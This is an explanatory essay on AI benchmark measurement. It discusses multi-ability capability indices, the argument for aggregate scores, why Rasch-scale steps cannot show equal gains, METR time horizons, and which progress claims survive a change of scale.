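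In 2026, a four-ability version of Epoch's index included human groups as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale can't rank both groups correctly on both tests. The four abilities were labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. The index put the best models above every human group on science but below the experts on fluid intelligence. It also predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version did.

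The data were too sparse to determine these four abilities on their own. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The builders therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert groups on every ability, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The assumption about releases makes this version poorly suited to measuring gains between generations, because it raises a new model's estimated abilities before its scores are considered.

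Another way to test how many abilities matter is to see how well they predict models' results on new questions. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, combined several abilities per model with a numerical summary of each question's text. Across 11 sets of questions, their method ranked models on unseen questions from the same set better than a one-ability method did. Its performance on other sets varied widely, and its predictions of which questions there would be hard for a given model were often close to chance. A logistic regression without a small set of shared abilities also did about as well on some sets, so the results are clearer evidence for describing models in detail than for any particular number of abilities.

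### The case for keeping one number

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly even when they test different subjects. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Epoch AI notes that some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which perform differently on almost any task. Neighbouring generations are much closer in ability, so the correlations probably overstate how consistently benchmarks would rank them.

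Separate scores are also noisier than a combined one. Paquin and Jain found that 22% of the top 50 models on MMLU overall were not in the top 50 on its science and mathematics questions. But 14% also dropped out when they drew random sets of questions of the same size, and 22% did when they drew whole subjects at random. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using fewer questions, which weakens it as an argument for separate scores. Likewise, in the invented benchmark, only the overall gain was clearly significant.

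A weighted total can also be useful even if the questions don't all measure one ability. A consumer price index combines rents and food prices, which can move in opposite directions, but it is still useful because its weights reflect what households buy. A benchmark total can work the same way if the maintainers choose the weights for a stated purpose and fix them before testing. The gain in the total then measures improvement on that mixture of tasks.

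For a mixed-format benchmark, it is usually best to publish both the total, with fixed weights, and the gain on each format. The separate gains matter most when scores rise on one format and fall on the other, or when a differential item functioning (DIF) test shows that new models behave differently on one format.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI describes its index as linear and says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though other quantities need not be linear in index points. It interprets a steeper trend as faster progress. That would be wrong if a point represented more progress in some parts of the scale than in others.

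The objection is that the scores can't establish equal steps. Take the Rasch model, with ability θ and difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Now replace every ability with φ = exp(θ) and every difficulty with β = exp(b), and write the curve as

P = φ / (φ + β).

The two formulas give the same probability for every model on every item. A model of ability 0, 1 or 2 has a 27%, 50% or 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly. On the new scale, which replaces θ with exp(θ), the abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, the difficulty is 2.7, and the chances are the same. But the gains change from 1 and 1 to 1.7 and 4.7, so steady progress looks like acceleration. Replacing θ with −exp(−θ) instead gives abilities of −1, −0.37 and −0.14, and progress appears to slow down.

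All three versions predict the same answers, so no set of answers can show which is right. The same holds for the two-parameter model, for guessing floors and for Epoch's benchmark curves. Any change of scale that keeps the AI models in the same order will fit equally well, provided the curves are changed to match.

Defenders of the Rasch scale reply that each logit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. On the exponentiated scale, going from 1 to 2 doubles the odds, while going from 2 to 3 multiplies them by only 1.5. This is a good reason to prefer θ for describing how well models answer questions, but a weaker reason to treat θ as an amount of, say, mathematical ability, because doubling the odds of answering exam questions correctly may not mean a fixed improvement in doing mathematics. Also, the factor is the same across items only if all items discriminate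 equally, and Epoch's index gives each benchmark its own slope.

The size of the steps also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and Ho and colleagues' benchmark data gave little basis for choosing one. Mokken scaling, a method from educational testing, assumes no particular shape, only that the chance of success rises with ability. It fits more kinds of data, but it only ranks models and doesn't measure the gaps between them.

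Testing specialists argued about this long before language models existed. IQ scores look evenly spaced because test-makers convert ranks to a normal curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal by construction. The psychologist Joel Michell has criticised his field for assuming that abilities are quantities without testing that hypothesis. The closest parallel to comparing AI generations is vertical scaling, which links tests for successive school years to measure children's growth. Differences between children can seem to shrink or widen with age depending on the scaling method, and the test data offer little basis for choosing a method.

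### Using human working time as the unit

One reply is to express ability in a unit that has a meaning outside the test. Some education researchers convert test-score gains into differences in later schooling or earnings. For AI models, METR uses the time that people need for a task. In simplified form, its model is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI model's time horizon and α is the slope. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The horizon itself is the exponentiated ability, measured in minutes. Minutes have a true zero and equal units, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning.

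The same progress can therefore look very different when graphed on the index and on the time horizon. Epoch AI estimated that 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that relation held, a steady gain of 15 points a year would be a straight line on the index, while the time horizon would grow eightfold every year.

Minutes are a clear unit, but equal numbers of minutes may not be equal gains in capability. After METR's correction in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between them would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Most people would find the second description more plausible, but the measurements alone don't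 determine which is right.

Human working time may also rise exponentially with difficulty. A child learning multiplication can take thousands of times longer than a mathematics student to solve a hard problem, yet few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. If a fixed improvement in skill cuts working time by a fixed proportion, steady improvement in AI models would produce exponential growth in their time horizons.

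If the people timed on the tasks had been more skilled and had finished each one in half the time, every model's time horizon would halve and the ratios between them would stay the same. The trend would change only if the difference in speed varied with the length of the task.

An evaluator could time experts on the items of a mixed-format benchmark in the same way. The result would support a claim such as "B can answer questions that take experts twice as long as the ones A can answer", which is clear even if people disagree about how much more capable that makes B.

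### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims hold on every scale that keeps the models in order, and others depend on the scale.

| Claim | After an order-preserving change of scale |
|---|---|
| B is more able than A | Stays true |
| B's expected score on these 100 items is 14 points higher than A's | Stays true |
| The whole gain from A to C is larger than the part from A to B | Stays true |
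| Developer X went from A's level to B's level faster than developer Y | Stays true |
| The gain from B to C is larger than the gain from A to B | Can reverse |
| Progress was twice as fast after a certain date | Can change or disappear |

Expected scores do not change, because they come from the probabilities, which stay the same. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, so a reader can convert a rise on the index into gains on specific benchmarks and judge whether those gains matter.

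The comparison between developers still holds because both cover the same part of the scale. If X takes 8 months to get from A's level to B's and Y takes 12, relabelling the levels changes neither figure. The same is true of a statement that one developer is six months behind another. Evaluators can often compare speeds this way, but it doesn't help with the frontier as a whole, which covers each part of the scale only once.

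Claims that frontier progress has sped up, including the acceleration Epoch AI dates to April 2024, therefore depend on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, and on which benchmarks the index contains. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning entered the data around the time reasoning models appeared, and benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If the newer tests favour what reasoning models are good at, part of the apparent acceleration could come from a change in what the index measures.

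The time horizon may have a similar problem. METR's tasks include a group of short software tasks and a group of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, a steady improvement would look faster once models moved from the first group to the second. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, and a real acceleration could also have happened.

An evaluator who wants to claim that improvement is accelerating should check this on several reasonable scales, such as logits, percentage points on a fixed set of items, and human working time. The claim is stronger if it holds on all of them, though each scale is still a choice. If it holds on only one, the evaluator should name that scale.
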